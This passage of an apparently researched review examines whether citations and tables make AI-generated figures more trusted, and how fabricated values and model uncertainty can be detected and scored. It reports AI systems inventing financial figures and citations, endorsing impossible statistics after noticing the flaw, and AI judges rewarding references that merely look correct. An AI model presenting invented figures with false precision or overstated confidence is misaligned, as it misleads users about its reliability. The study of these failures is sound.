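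According to the abstract of *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, trust rose even when the citations were random. The detailed results in the supplement are less clear. A citation adds 0.394 points to trust on a ten-point scale, but a random citation loses 0.268 of those points, leaving a gain of about 0.13. Ding and colleagues report no direct test of whether this gain differs from zero. Their code also treats the ten ratings from each participant as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

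Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 checked at least one by holding the mouse over it, which showed its web address. They checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them. When the citations they checked were random, trust averaged 7.55, no higher than for answers without citations.

In the second, much larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries at the top of its search results. Adding references to the same text raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. For some answers, the researchers then replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, which changed trust by −0.021, too little to distinguish from zero.

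Li and Aral conclude that references induce trust even when they are hallucinated, but they tested only a mild form of hallucination. They altered a single link in an answer, and in five of the seven answers, the altered link was dead rather than misleading. A reader would have had to click it to notice anything wrong.

Two of the nine answers were wrong to begin with, so Li and Aral left them out of the test with altered links but kept them in the main comparison. One, on adult vaccines, gave a much narrower age range for a booster than the article it cited. The other, on government policy to fight inflation, included measures against *deflation*, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly raised trust in the inflation answer, one of only three topics where they did, but not in the vaccine answer. Two answers are too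 few to prove much, but they are the closest these experiments come to real AI errors with real citations that should have revealed them.

### Why the voting results conflict

Votes from comparison sites are less conclusive than experiments, but the voters ask their own questions. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from members of the public, who entered a request, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search and voted for one. In about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it.

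SciArena, with 20,832 votes, works similarly but serves researchers. Both models answer from the same 30 passages, which a search system has already picked from scientific papers. The table gives the estimates of γ for the two platforms. A positive estimate means that a feature was associated with winning votes.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena (Miroyan and colleagues) | SciArena (Zhao and colleagues) |
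|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, together with contradicting ones |
| More contradicting citations | no significant effect | included in the row above |

A γ of 0.27 means that a one-unit advantage raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%, if the two answers are otherwise equal. In Search Arena, irrelevant citations were associated with getting votes almost as strongly as supporting ones. But in SciArena, answers lost votes when their citations didn't support them.

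The voters are the most obvious difference. SciArena's first group consisted of 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training for the task. They could often tell from an author and year whether a paper was a suitable citation. People asking a search engine about an unfamiliar topic usually can't, so they may treat any citation as a good sign. This would match the Eriksson experiment, in which people who knew mathematics were not impressed by a meaningless equation.

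Search Arena's voters did, however, favor answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and they were less likely to choose ones that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles may be too broad for the question or out of date on recent events.

What counted as "irrelevant" may also explain part of the gap. Some of the irrelevant citations in Search Arena turned out to point to a loosely related page, or to one from which the model had inferred slightly too much. Such a citation could still be useful to someone who wants to read more. An answer with many cited claims, relevant or not, is also likely to be longer and cover more ground, which voters may like regardless of the citations. Neither platform assigned citations at random, so these explanations can't be ruled out.

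In August 2026, Hou and colleagues reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and found that people preferred answers with fewer citations. When one answer's lead in citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. This seems to contradict the small positive estimate of 0.039 from the same platform, but the two analyses addressed different questions.

Hou and colleagues also included the diversity of the sources, which they calculated as

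$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. If it cites each of them three times, it has twelve citations instead of four, but its diversity is still 2. So when the analysis holds diversity constant, "more citations" largely means citing the same papers again. Voters seem to have disliked that, perhaps because it clutters the text. Greater diversity raised the chance of winning by 1.8 points per standard deviation. Adding four *new* papers would raise both numbers, and the net effect could go either way.

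The reanalysis also accounted for length, unique content, the models and the subject, while the original added style features to a simpler ranking model. SciArena voters had access to the cited sources, which may have made padding easier to spot.

A second dataset in the same paper, ResearchQA, has only 169 usable comparisons. Some of its answers had citation numbers with no matching entry in the reference list, or entries with no matching citation number, which a reader can notice without opening a source. A one-standard-deviation increase in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning among human judges by 10.1 points. The four AI judges showed no comparable penalty.

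The AI judges were less likely to pick an answer when the researchers shuffled the words in its reference titles or changed the publication years. Swapping the web addresses so that each title linked to the wrong page had much less effect, and only two of the four judges reacted to it reliably. The judges could not open the links, so they had little except appearance by which to assess the references. If developers train a chatbot on such judgments, they will reward it more for well-formed references than for correct ones.

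The experiments provide modest evidence that citations raise trust among people who mostly don't check them. The votes suggest that expertise and access to the sources can weaken or reverse the advantage of bad citations. But votes don't measure belief, since someone may choose the answer with more links because it gives them more to read, and still doubt every figure in it.

### The missing experiment with tables

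None of this research shows whether people believe a wrong figure more in a table like Bing's than in a sentence. No published experiment seems to have shown people the same AI error in both forms. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of "presentation format", but the term referred to whether a model's reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or at the press of a button. This had no significant effect on the 68 participants' trust.

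The test would be easy to build. One group would read an incorrect statement, "Gap's operating margin was 5.9%, and Lululemon's was 20.7%", and another would see the same numbers and labels in a table. Other groups would see the correct figures in each form. Without them, the researchers could not tell whether a table makes people worse at spotting errors or just raises their trust in all figures. Participants would rate how likely each figure was to be right, then decide whether to use it or spend time looking it up, since people can rely on a figure they doubt or check one they believe.

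The effect of a table on credibility is hard to predict. A table can make figures seem more reliable because it leaves little room for "about" or "according to" and resembles the accounts and reports in which people are used to finding checked numbers. But it also lines up figures so that an odd one stands out. A reader who knows clothing retailers might pass over a margin in a paragraph but question the same number in a column of five competitors.

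Such an experiment would also need to be large. If a table's effect were as small as that of legible type (*d* = 0.13), the experiment would need about 930 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold. With 30 people per group, as in the original graph study, a true effect of that size would usually go undetected, and any significant result would greatly exaggerate it.

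## Whether readers can tell fabricated values from real ones

Exact decimals and neat tables would matter less if readers could spot invented figures. Researchers have tested whether people can spot them by eye, whether programs can find statistical traces that people miss, and whether other AI models can detect impossible figures. Most of this work has looked at whole tables or single claims rather than the separate cells of one answer.

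### Fifty tables judged by eye

Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, showed three computer science doctoral students 50 tables of results, half from real papers on language technology and half from papers that an AI had made up. The students saw each table alone, in random order, and judged whether it was generated or written by a human. They scored an AUC of 0.66.

AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen fabricated table gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. For a single judge who answers only yes or no, the AUC is the average of the share of fabricated tables caught and the share of real tables accepted as real. A score of 0.66 would mean the judge classified about 33 of the 50 tables correctly.

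With so few tables, the 95% interval is roughly 0.51 to 0.81 by a standard approximation, so the students could have been barely better than chance or fairly good. The interval doesn't account for differences between students, which can't be estimated from only three people. Huang and colleagues call the test exploratory.

It's hard to say whether ordinary readers would do worse than the students. The students read such tables for their work and knew that some were fake. Nobody gives chatbot users that warning. On the other hand, the students saw no surrounding text and had no source to check. They also judged where a whole table came from, whereas a reader of the Bing table would have to pick out a wrong cell from among correct ones.

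### Comparing the headings with the digits

The rest of *TAB-AUDIT* tests whether software can do better. It starts from the idea that a model can easily imitate the headings of a results table, because it was trained on thousands of them, but is less able to imitate numbers from real measurements.

The main dataset has 1,012 recent papers by people and 976 by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with 5,284 tables in all. GPT-4o worked from the abstracts of real papers on similar topics and ran no experiments, so it invented every result. The method then treats each table as follows:

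1. Replace every number with a placeholder, leaving the title, headings and row labels.
2. In a second copy, keep only the numbers and split them into digits, so that 12.34 becomes "1 2 . 3 4".
3. Have a separate language model, such as the old and small GPT-2, calculate how surprising each copy is.
4. Compare the two scores.

The measure of surprise is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

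$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The mismatch score for a table *T* is

$$f(T) = \text{sign}(z)\,\log(1 + |z|), \qquad z = \text{PPL}(\text{digits}) - \text{PPL}(\text{headings})$$

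Subtracting the headings' perplexity from the digits' removes some of the effect of the subject, since an obscure topic may make a whole table surprising. The logarithm keeps a few extreme tables from dominating. If the digits have a perplexity of 12 and the headings 5, the score is log(12 − 5 + 1), or about 2.1. In fabricated papers, the digits were more often surprising compared with the headings.

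The full detector also uses each table's shape and simple statistics about its numbers. It takes the median of each feature across all the tables in a paper, then passes the medians to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

| What the detector uses | AUC on GPT-4o papers |
|---|---|
| Mismatch score alone | 0.64 to 0.79, depending on the scoring model |
| Statistics about the numbers alone | 0.950 |
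| Table shape alone | 0.963 |
| Everything | 0.987 |

The mismatch is the weakest row here, although Huang and colleagues present it as the key signal. A detector that uses only table shape, such as the number of rows and columns, does almost as well as the complete one without using any of the values. GPT-4o wrote all its papers from one structured template, so the detector may partly have learned to recognize that template.

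The results for an unfamiliar generator support the same conclusion. The AUC fell to 0.883 when the detector had to distinguish 197 papers by the later GPT-5.2 from 203 by people. That figure overstates the detector's usefulness to a journal, which would need a threshold that rarely accuses honest authors. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of human papers, the detector caught 93% of the GPT-4o papers but only 22% of the GPT-5.2 ones.

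If 100 of 10,000 submitted papers were fabricated with GPT-5.2, the detector would flag about 22 of them, along with about 495 honest papers. Fewer than one in twenty flagged papers would be fabricated.

### Too regular, with too few decimals

The plain statistics are easier to interpret than the mismatch, and a person could in principle check them by hand.

| Average across tables | Human papers | GPT-4o papers |
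|---|---|---|
| Rows where one number is the difference between two others | 50% | 24% |
| Numbers equal to the table's most common value | 11% | 20% |
| Columns that only rise or only fall | 19% | 42% |
| Decimal places | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Real experiments tend to give mixed results, with a new method winning on one test and losing on the next. Their tables also contain arithmetic, such as the gain from one listed score to another. Huang and colleagues reproduce a GPT-4o table in which a method called the "Proposed Framework" beats the baseline throughout. Two smaller models produced tables with similar patterns.

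The invented tables had fewer decimal places than the real ones, even though a model can easily add digits. A reader who treated extra decimals as a warning sign would therefore have suspected the real tables. The average number of decimal places also varied less from table to table in the invented set (a standard deviation of 0.57 places, against 1.05 for human papers).

These habits are weak evidence that any one table is fabricated. People also sort columns of real data, and a growing company's real revenue can rise every year.

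### Why a verdict on a paper can't find the invented cell

Every feature in *TAB-AUDIT* describes a table as a whole, and the detector then takes the median of each feature across a paper's tables. If one table in five is fabricated, the medians will mostly reflect the other four, a weakness Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A single invented cell in a genuine table would have even less effect.

Scoring cells separately wouldn't be an easy fix, because a figure like 5.9 gives the scoring model only two digits and a decimal point to work with. An invented figure can also look more typical than a true one. The operating margin Bing invented for Gap, for example, was an ordinary number for a clothing retailer.

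Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on 1,469 papers from a leading language-technology conference, where nobody knows which papers, if any, are fabricated. It flagged 17 of them, or 1.2%. The detector's threshold is meant to flag 5% of honest papers, which would be about 73 if all the papers were honest, so the 17 flags are no evidence of fraud. The researchers say that a flag should only lead to a manual review.

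### Models lean towards small digits

A different statistical trace concerns the digits themselves. Benford's law describes the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers, such as populations and company accounts. The probability that a number starts with the digit *d* is

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

which gives about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that a large public collection of training text follows this pattern closely, and asked whether models pick it up.

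One study tested six open models on seven kinds of arithmetic problem whose correct answers, taken together, use every digit equally often. All six produced too many small digits. Mistral-7B, for instance, often used the digit 1 more than 12% of the time, when 10% would have been right. The bias was stronger in its wrong answers, where the first wrong digit followed a distribution close to Benford's law. Another model, asked to double the last number in a list ending 1.81, 8.26, took 1.81 to be the last.

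To test whether the bias causes errors, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favored the digit 1. This corrected between 0.2% and 5% of all answers, depending on the model and task. It also made some correct answers wrong, so overall accuracy rose or fell by less than 1.5 points. The bias seems to cause some mistakes, but probably not many.

The first digit can't show whether a single figure is fabricated, because many true figures start with 1. Checking the first digits of a large set of figures may not help much either. Auditors sometimes apply Benford's law to accounts because people who make up numbers tend to use the first digits too evenly. A model whose errors already lean towards Benford's law might pass that check more easily than a human fraudster. This is speculative, because the experiments covered arithmetic mistakes by small models (7 to 9 billion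 parameters), not invented facts.

### Financial figures that only the source can expose

The detectors described so far look for signs of fabrication in the output alone. A program that also has the source document can check whether each figure appears there. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses this approach and sorts fabricated financial claims into three levels by how hard they are for software to find.

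Versions of a small model, Mistral-7B, summarized 240 financial texts, 80 of them excerpts from real annual filings. One version had extra training on financial writing, and another also had training on financial knowledge and calculation. The table shows the share of summaries that the automatic check flagged at each level.

| Level and example | Original model | Financial writing | Writing, knowledge and calculation |
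|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: an amount with a currency, "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert-explicit: an amount without one, "3.3 billion" | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert-implicit: a claim without an amount, "revenue increased" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

A claim is "overt" here if a program can find it by searching for a currency sign next to a number, even if a person would notice nothing wrong. One source text gave a company's data center revenue growth as 142% and included no dollar amounts. The model trained on financial writing produced a summary with revenue of "USD 1.3 billion", growth of 13% and an operating cash flow of "USD 1038 million". A reader without the source would see nothing odd in that summary, except perhaps the missing comma in "1038".

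Someone who read many of the summaries would have a better chance of spotting fabricated values, because they repeat. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of that model's output, and the fully trained model put "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries. Li and Liu call this template injection, meaning that the model had learned what a financial summary usually contains and supplied it regardless of the source text. A user who asks for only one summary never sees the repetition.

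The rates need some caution because the check also flagged accurate summaries. It flagged 35% of the original model's summaries of real filings that contained amounts, although Li and Liu say those summaries had copied the figures faithfully. Most of the original model's 17.9% for implicit claims was also accurate paraphrase. False alarms may have inflated the other models' rates on real filings too. But they can't explain the results for the 80 artificial texts without amounts, where both trained versions invented currency figures every time and the original model never did. The base model dates from 2023 and is tiny by current standards, so these rates are weak evidence about today's leading chatbots.

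### What another AI model notices

A user could also ask a second AI model whether the figures make sense, and many people already use models to combine reports. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether six models would notice impossible statistics.

In one scenario, colleagues at an investment firm discuss what share of a company's customers stay with it. Three sources put it between 45% and 48%. An analyst with data on 2,400 accounts puts it at 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The usual formula gives a margin of

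$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.017$$

or 1.7 percentage points either way, where the analyst reports 0.03. An interval that narrow would take about 8 million accounts. A second scenario, on advertising, has a *p*-value lower than the experiment's design allows. A third, on disease prevalence, has a correlation of 0.97 between measurements too unreliable to correlate above about 0.75.

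When asked to review the analyst's claim alone, all six models nearly always identified the impossible interval. Five of them identified the impossible correlation in 75% to 97% of reviews, while GPT-5.4 did so in 20%. Spotting the advertising flaw requires specialist knowledge, and no model found it more than 23% of the time. The models also criticized every valid claim they reviewed, so a complaint was evidence of a problem only if it named the right flaw.

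The models then read the whole discussion and gave their own estimate. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

where *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the others. If the analyst says 75% and the others average 46%, an estimate of 60.5% gives 0.5. Adding valid statistics to a description of the analyst's method raised this influence. Impossible statistics raised it by about 74% as much, when they should have added nothing.

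The models sometimes identified the problem but accepted the statistics anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the statistics in its reasoning in 29% of customer retention cases, but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those. In the disease scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that the correlation "could reflect overfitting", then cited it as a strength.

The 74% is an average over three different scenarios. A second measure is the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over every pattern of agreement between them. For customer retention, where the flaw is easiest to see, Opus gave the analyst a 60% share with no statistics, 72% with valid ones and 60% with impossible ones. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 followed the same pattern, so these three models largely ignored the impossible interval. In the advertising scenario, most models apparently didn't know anything was wrong.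 The disease scenario is the best evidence that models can fail to use their ability to spot a flaw. Five models could usually spot the flaw in isolation, yet all six gave the analyst more influence with the impossible correlation than with the valid one.

### Why a checklist made some models distrust everything

Pradhan and Goley then added instructions, but telling the models to evaluate all sources critically made little difference. The most detailed instructions were a checklist that named the relevant tests, such as whether an interval is too narrow for the sample, and told the models to give less weight to any source that failed. The table shows the analyst's influence (SPI) when nobody else in the discussion agreed with the analyst.

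| Model | Impossible statistics, before → with checklist | Valid statistics, before → with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley describe the result as "blanket skepticism", and Opus and Sonnet did give valid evidence much less weight. One likely reason is that these models find fault with any claim they are asked to review, and the checklist is an instruction to review. The study's design adds to the effect because only the analyst offered detailed statistics. Any extra suspicion of statistics therefore fell on the analyst, while a colleague's bare guess contained nothing to check.

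The models' internal activations suggest another reason. Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers on activations from Qwen and OLMo to tell valid statistics from impossible ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the classifiers averaged 0.87 and 0.88 when the claim stood alone, but 0.52 and 0.56 when it was part of the discussion. If the difference barely registers while a model is combining sources, an instruction to act on it may have little effect. However, these classifiers might have missed a more complex signal.

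The checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, so "blanket skepticism" is also too strong for the table as a whole. For GPT-5.4, the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.28, while trust in valid statistics hardly fell. Qwen and OLMo gave the analyst more weight with the checklist, whether the statistics were valid or impossible. But the checklist named the kinds of error in advance, which someone checking an unfamiliar report usually can't do.

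## What can be measured of a model's confidence in a figure

Readers are poor at spotting invented figures, and most detection programs assess a whole table at once. To mark the doubtful cells in a table, software needs a score for each figure, and the marks can be no more reliable than those scores. To get a score, developers can use the probability the model gave to each token, ask the model how confident it is, check whether repeated answers agree, or train a small program called a probe to read the model's internal activations.

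A useful score has to be calibrated, and it also has to be higher for right figures than for wrong ones, which is called discrimination. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *N* answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 figures a confidence of 90% and 40 others a confidence of 50%. If 42 of the 60 (70%) and 20 of the 40 (50%) are right, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

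Researchers measure discrimination with the AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. A good ECE doesn't guarantee a good AUC. A model that is right 62% of the time and attaches 62% to every figure has an ECE of zero, but its AUC is 0.5, and marking the figures in a table by their scores would make every cell look the same.

### The probability of the digits

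The simplest score is one minus the token's probability:

$$u(t) = 1 - P(t \mid \text{text so far})$$

Some developer interfaces return the logarithm of this probability, ℓ, which converts back as *P* = *e*<sup>ℓ</sup>. A figure usually takes several tokens, so software multiplies their probabilities. Suppose someone asks a model for Gap's operating margin and it answers 5.9%, as Bing did. With probabilities invented for illustration,

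$$P(5.9\%) = \underbrace{0.50}_{5} \times \underbrace{0.98}_{.} \times \underbrace{0.30}_{9} \times \underbrace{0.99}_{\%} \approx 0.15$$

and the uncertainty is 0.85. The percent sign belongs in the product because it shows that the number has ended. Without it, 5.9 would also get credit for 5.93 and 5.97. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) describes a similar precaution, which stops "2" from absorbing the probability of "20".

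An uncertainty of 0.85 can overstate how much the model's possible answers differ. If the model gives most of its remaining probability to 6 as the first digit, its likely answers may be 5.9% and 6.0%, but the calculation treats those as being as different as 5.9% and 60%.

The score also depends on how a model divides numbers into tokens. Qwen models and early versions of Llama use one token per digit, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models use a single token for a number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). A rule such as "mark every token below 0.5" would therefore flag different figures in different models, even if the models were equally unsure.

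Token probabilities also reflect the choice of wording. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model naming a new variable in a program has many good options, so each gets a low probability although none is a mistake. The opposite problem presumably affects tables. A model that wrote 5.9% in its opening paragraph is likely to give that number a probability close to 1 when copying it into a table, however weak the original guess was.

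Outside developers often can't get token probabilities at all. In late 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for only the 20 most likely tokens, according to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), and some other companies returned fewer.

### One margin, ten answers

Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's probabilities. Software asks the same question several times, with the usual randomness in the choice of tokens, and compares the answers. Suppose ten requests for Gap's operating margin produce these percentages:

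5.9, 6.2, 5.7, 6.1, 5.9, 6.3, 5.6, 6.0, 6.7, 5.8

The agreement with the first answer, *x*<sub>1</sub>, is the share of the other answers within a tolerance τ:

$$A = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left(|x_i - x_1| \leq \tau\right)$$

Agreement is 0.11 if the tolerance is zero, because only one of the other nine answers is exactly 5.9. It rises to 0.89 with a tolerance of half a point, because only 6.7 falls outside that range. The right choice of tolerance depends on what the reader needs the figure for.

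Semantic entropy is a version of this for answers in words. It groups the answers by meaning, usually with another model as the judge, and calculates

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of answers in group *c*. Zero means that all the answers agree. If every distinct number counts as a separate meaning, the ten margins have an entropy of 3.1 bits, close to the maximum of 3.3. If numbers that round to the same whole percentage count as one meaning, nine answers are 6 and one is 7, and the entropy drops to 0.47 bits.

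The spread also shows how many digits to keep. The ten answers average 6.02, with a standard deviation *s* of 0.32. Under the convention for significant figures, a reasonable rule is to keep

$$d = \left\lfloor -\log_{10}(2s) \right\rfloor$$

decimals. One decimal place would imply an error of at most 0.05 points, which is much less than 0.32. A whole number allows 0.5, so the rule gives zero decimals, and the answer becomes 6%. A stricter rule based on two standard deviations, or 0.64 points, would not support even the bare 6 and would call for a range, from about 5.4% to 6.7%.

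Gap's actual operating margins, 3.9% adjusted and 4.6% unadjusted, are both outside the range.

### Ten identical wrong answers

Suppose the model has Gap's report in front of it, and someone asks it ten times for the adjusted gross margin. It answers 37.4% every time, and the digits have a combined probability of 0.94. The entropy of the answers is zero, so the rounding rule gives no reason to drop a digit. But the correct figure is 38.7%, and the model has given the unadjusted margin each time, as Bing did.

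Agreement misses the mistake because it measures only one part of the error. For a model that answers at random around some average,

$$\text{average squared error} = s^2 + b^2$$

where *s* is the spread of the answers and *b* is the distance from their average to the truth. Sampling estimates *s*. In this case *s* is zero and *b* is 1.3 points, and asking a thousand times would not change either. Even in the earlier example, where the answers varied, the spread accounted for only about 2% of the squared error against the adjusted margin.

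This kind of error can come from a mislabeled source, a mistake copied among many websites, or a bias towards certain digits. Software can detect it only by checking the model's answers against something else, such as the company's accounts.

### Confidence stated in numbers and words

A chatbot can also state its confidence, which works with any model and takes almost no extra computation. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models this way in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Across six sets of questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time.

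In LifeEval, one of the sets, the models received a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at death, and gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the true probability from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%.

Five models marketed for reasoning, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did well on LifeEval, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150 for six ordinary chat models. This calibration may not carry over to a half-remembered fact such as a retailer's margin, because a model can work out the spread of human lifespans from common knowledge, while nobody publishes a table of probabilities for the margin. The stated confidences were round numbers in 91% of the chat models' answers and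 61% of the reasoning models'.

A model's confidence in a figure is also biased upward when the model has just written that figure. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in the same answer when it appeared as their own and when it appeared as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was near zero when they appeared as the user's but reached 60% when they appeared as the model's.

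A related method, P(True), measures confidence as the probability a model gives the token "True" when asked whether its answer is true. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) found that no method was best in every case. On a set of hard factual questions, P(True) distinguished the open model gpt-oss-120b's correct answers from its incorrect ones no better than chance (AUC 0.49), while a method based on repeated answers reached 0.78. For GPT-5 mini on the same questions, asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked better than repeated answers, at 0.81 against 0.73.

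### Ranges that are too narrow

For a figure, a range is often more useful than a probability. If a model gives 95% ranges for many figures, about 95% of the ranges should contain the true value. Several recent tests have measured how many do.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked models for orders of magnitude, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models for population statistics that do not appear in print, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) used 1,000 forecasting questions from the news and let the models search older articles. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave models a dataset and asked for estimates based on it.

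| Test | Stated level | Ranges containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9% to 44%, depending on the model and settings |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1%, depending on the model |
| Leban and colleagues | 95% | 39% across all models |

In the last test, which included some of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the tasks that had a single right answer, well ahead of the others, but only 46% of its ranges contained the true value. Strong models can evidently analyze data well and still misjudge how far off an estimate might be.

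The models hardly adjusted their ranges when Epstein and colleagues asked for more certainty. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the truth 63% of the time at a stated confidence of 90%, and 64% of the time at 99%. Ranges built from the same model's token probabilities did better, at 85% and 90%, so the probabilities held information that the stated ranges left out. These were small, cheap models, and the comparison covered only one of them.

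In the forecasting test, most models' ranges contained the true value more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. Telling GPT-5.4 to give a 90% range, instead of a range with no stated confidence level, raised its coverage (the share of ranges that contained the true value) from 68% to 75%.

More reasoning raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73% on the forecasts but made no consistent difference on the population statistics. One plausible reason is that the forecasting questions in that comparison came with background information to reason about, whereas longer reasoning can't supply a statistic the model has never seen.

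A wide range can still miss the true value. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models predicted how well algorithms would perform. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the algorithms' true confidence intervals, yet the median model's ranges contained the result only 13.9% of the time, compared with 36.5% for ranges chosen at random.

Statisticians can correct the ranges afterwards with conformal prediction. In the version used by Epstein and colleagues, the model first gives ranges from *L* to *U* for *n* questions whose answers *y* are known. The miss for each question is

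$$s_i = \max\{L_i - y_i,\; y_i - U_i\}$$

which is negative when the truth is inside the range. To get 90% ranges from 99 such questions, sort the misses from smallest to largest and take the 90th. If it is 1.4 points, every new range gets 1.4 points wider at both ends, so 5% to 7% becomes 3.6% to 8.4%. This brought the ranges close to the stated level in the test on orders of magnitude, and a similar method did so for most of the population statistics.

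The guarantee holds on average, and only for new questions that resemble the old ones. A company that extracts the same margins from thousands of filings could collect similar questions, but someone who asks a chatbot one unusual question has none.

### Probes and SpanUQ

Probes are meant to estimate from a single answer what repeated sampling would show. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave an older model, Llama-2-7B, series of numbers to continue and drew 100 continuations of each. They then trained probes on the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. Before the model had written any digits, the probes correctly predicted the order of magnitude of its answer more than 90% of the time, and their estimates closely tracked how widely its answers would spread.

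*SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, July 2026) extended the idea to individual claims in ordinary text, giving the kind of score needed to mark a single figure as uncertain. In the paper's example, "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901," SpanUQ gives "Polish physicist" an uncertainty of 0.08 and "1901" an uncertainty of 0.81 (the year was 1903).

To train the probe, the researchers collected a model's answers to about 20,000 prompts, including trivia questions and requests for biographies. For each prompt they also sampled 20 more answers. A judging model split the original answer into claims, about 293,000 in all, and checked whether each new answer supported or contradicted them. The target score for a claim is

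$$u^* = \frac{\text{contradicting answers}}{\text{supporting answers} + \text{contradicting answers}}$$

If 12 answers support a date, 3 contradict it and 5 don't mention it, the score is 3/15, or 0.2. After training, the probe reads the model's activations for a single answer, finds the spans and estimates this score for each. This adds less than 3% to the model's running time.

The table compares SpanUQ with other scores for the open model Qwen3-14B. The last column uses 2,000 claims that five people judged true or false. Before any filtering, 18.6% of the claims were wrong.

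| Score | AUC for predicting disagreement | Errors left after removing the most uncertain 20% |
|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 0.939 | 10.5% |
| Simpler probe, told where the spans are | 0.881 | 12.8% |
| Agreement across 10 answers, one score per answer | 0.808 | 16.1% |
| Token entropy | 0.603 | 15.2% |
| Stated confidence | 0.593 | 16.4% |
| P(True) | 0.526 | 16.8% |

The AUC column favors SpanUQ because the labels come from disagreement between samples, which the probe learned to predict. Human judgments are a fairer test. SpanUQ still leads on them, but agreement across ten answers falls behind token entropy, probably in part because the agreement measure gives every claim in an answer the same score.

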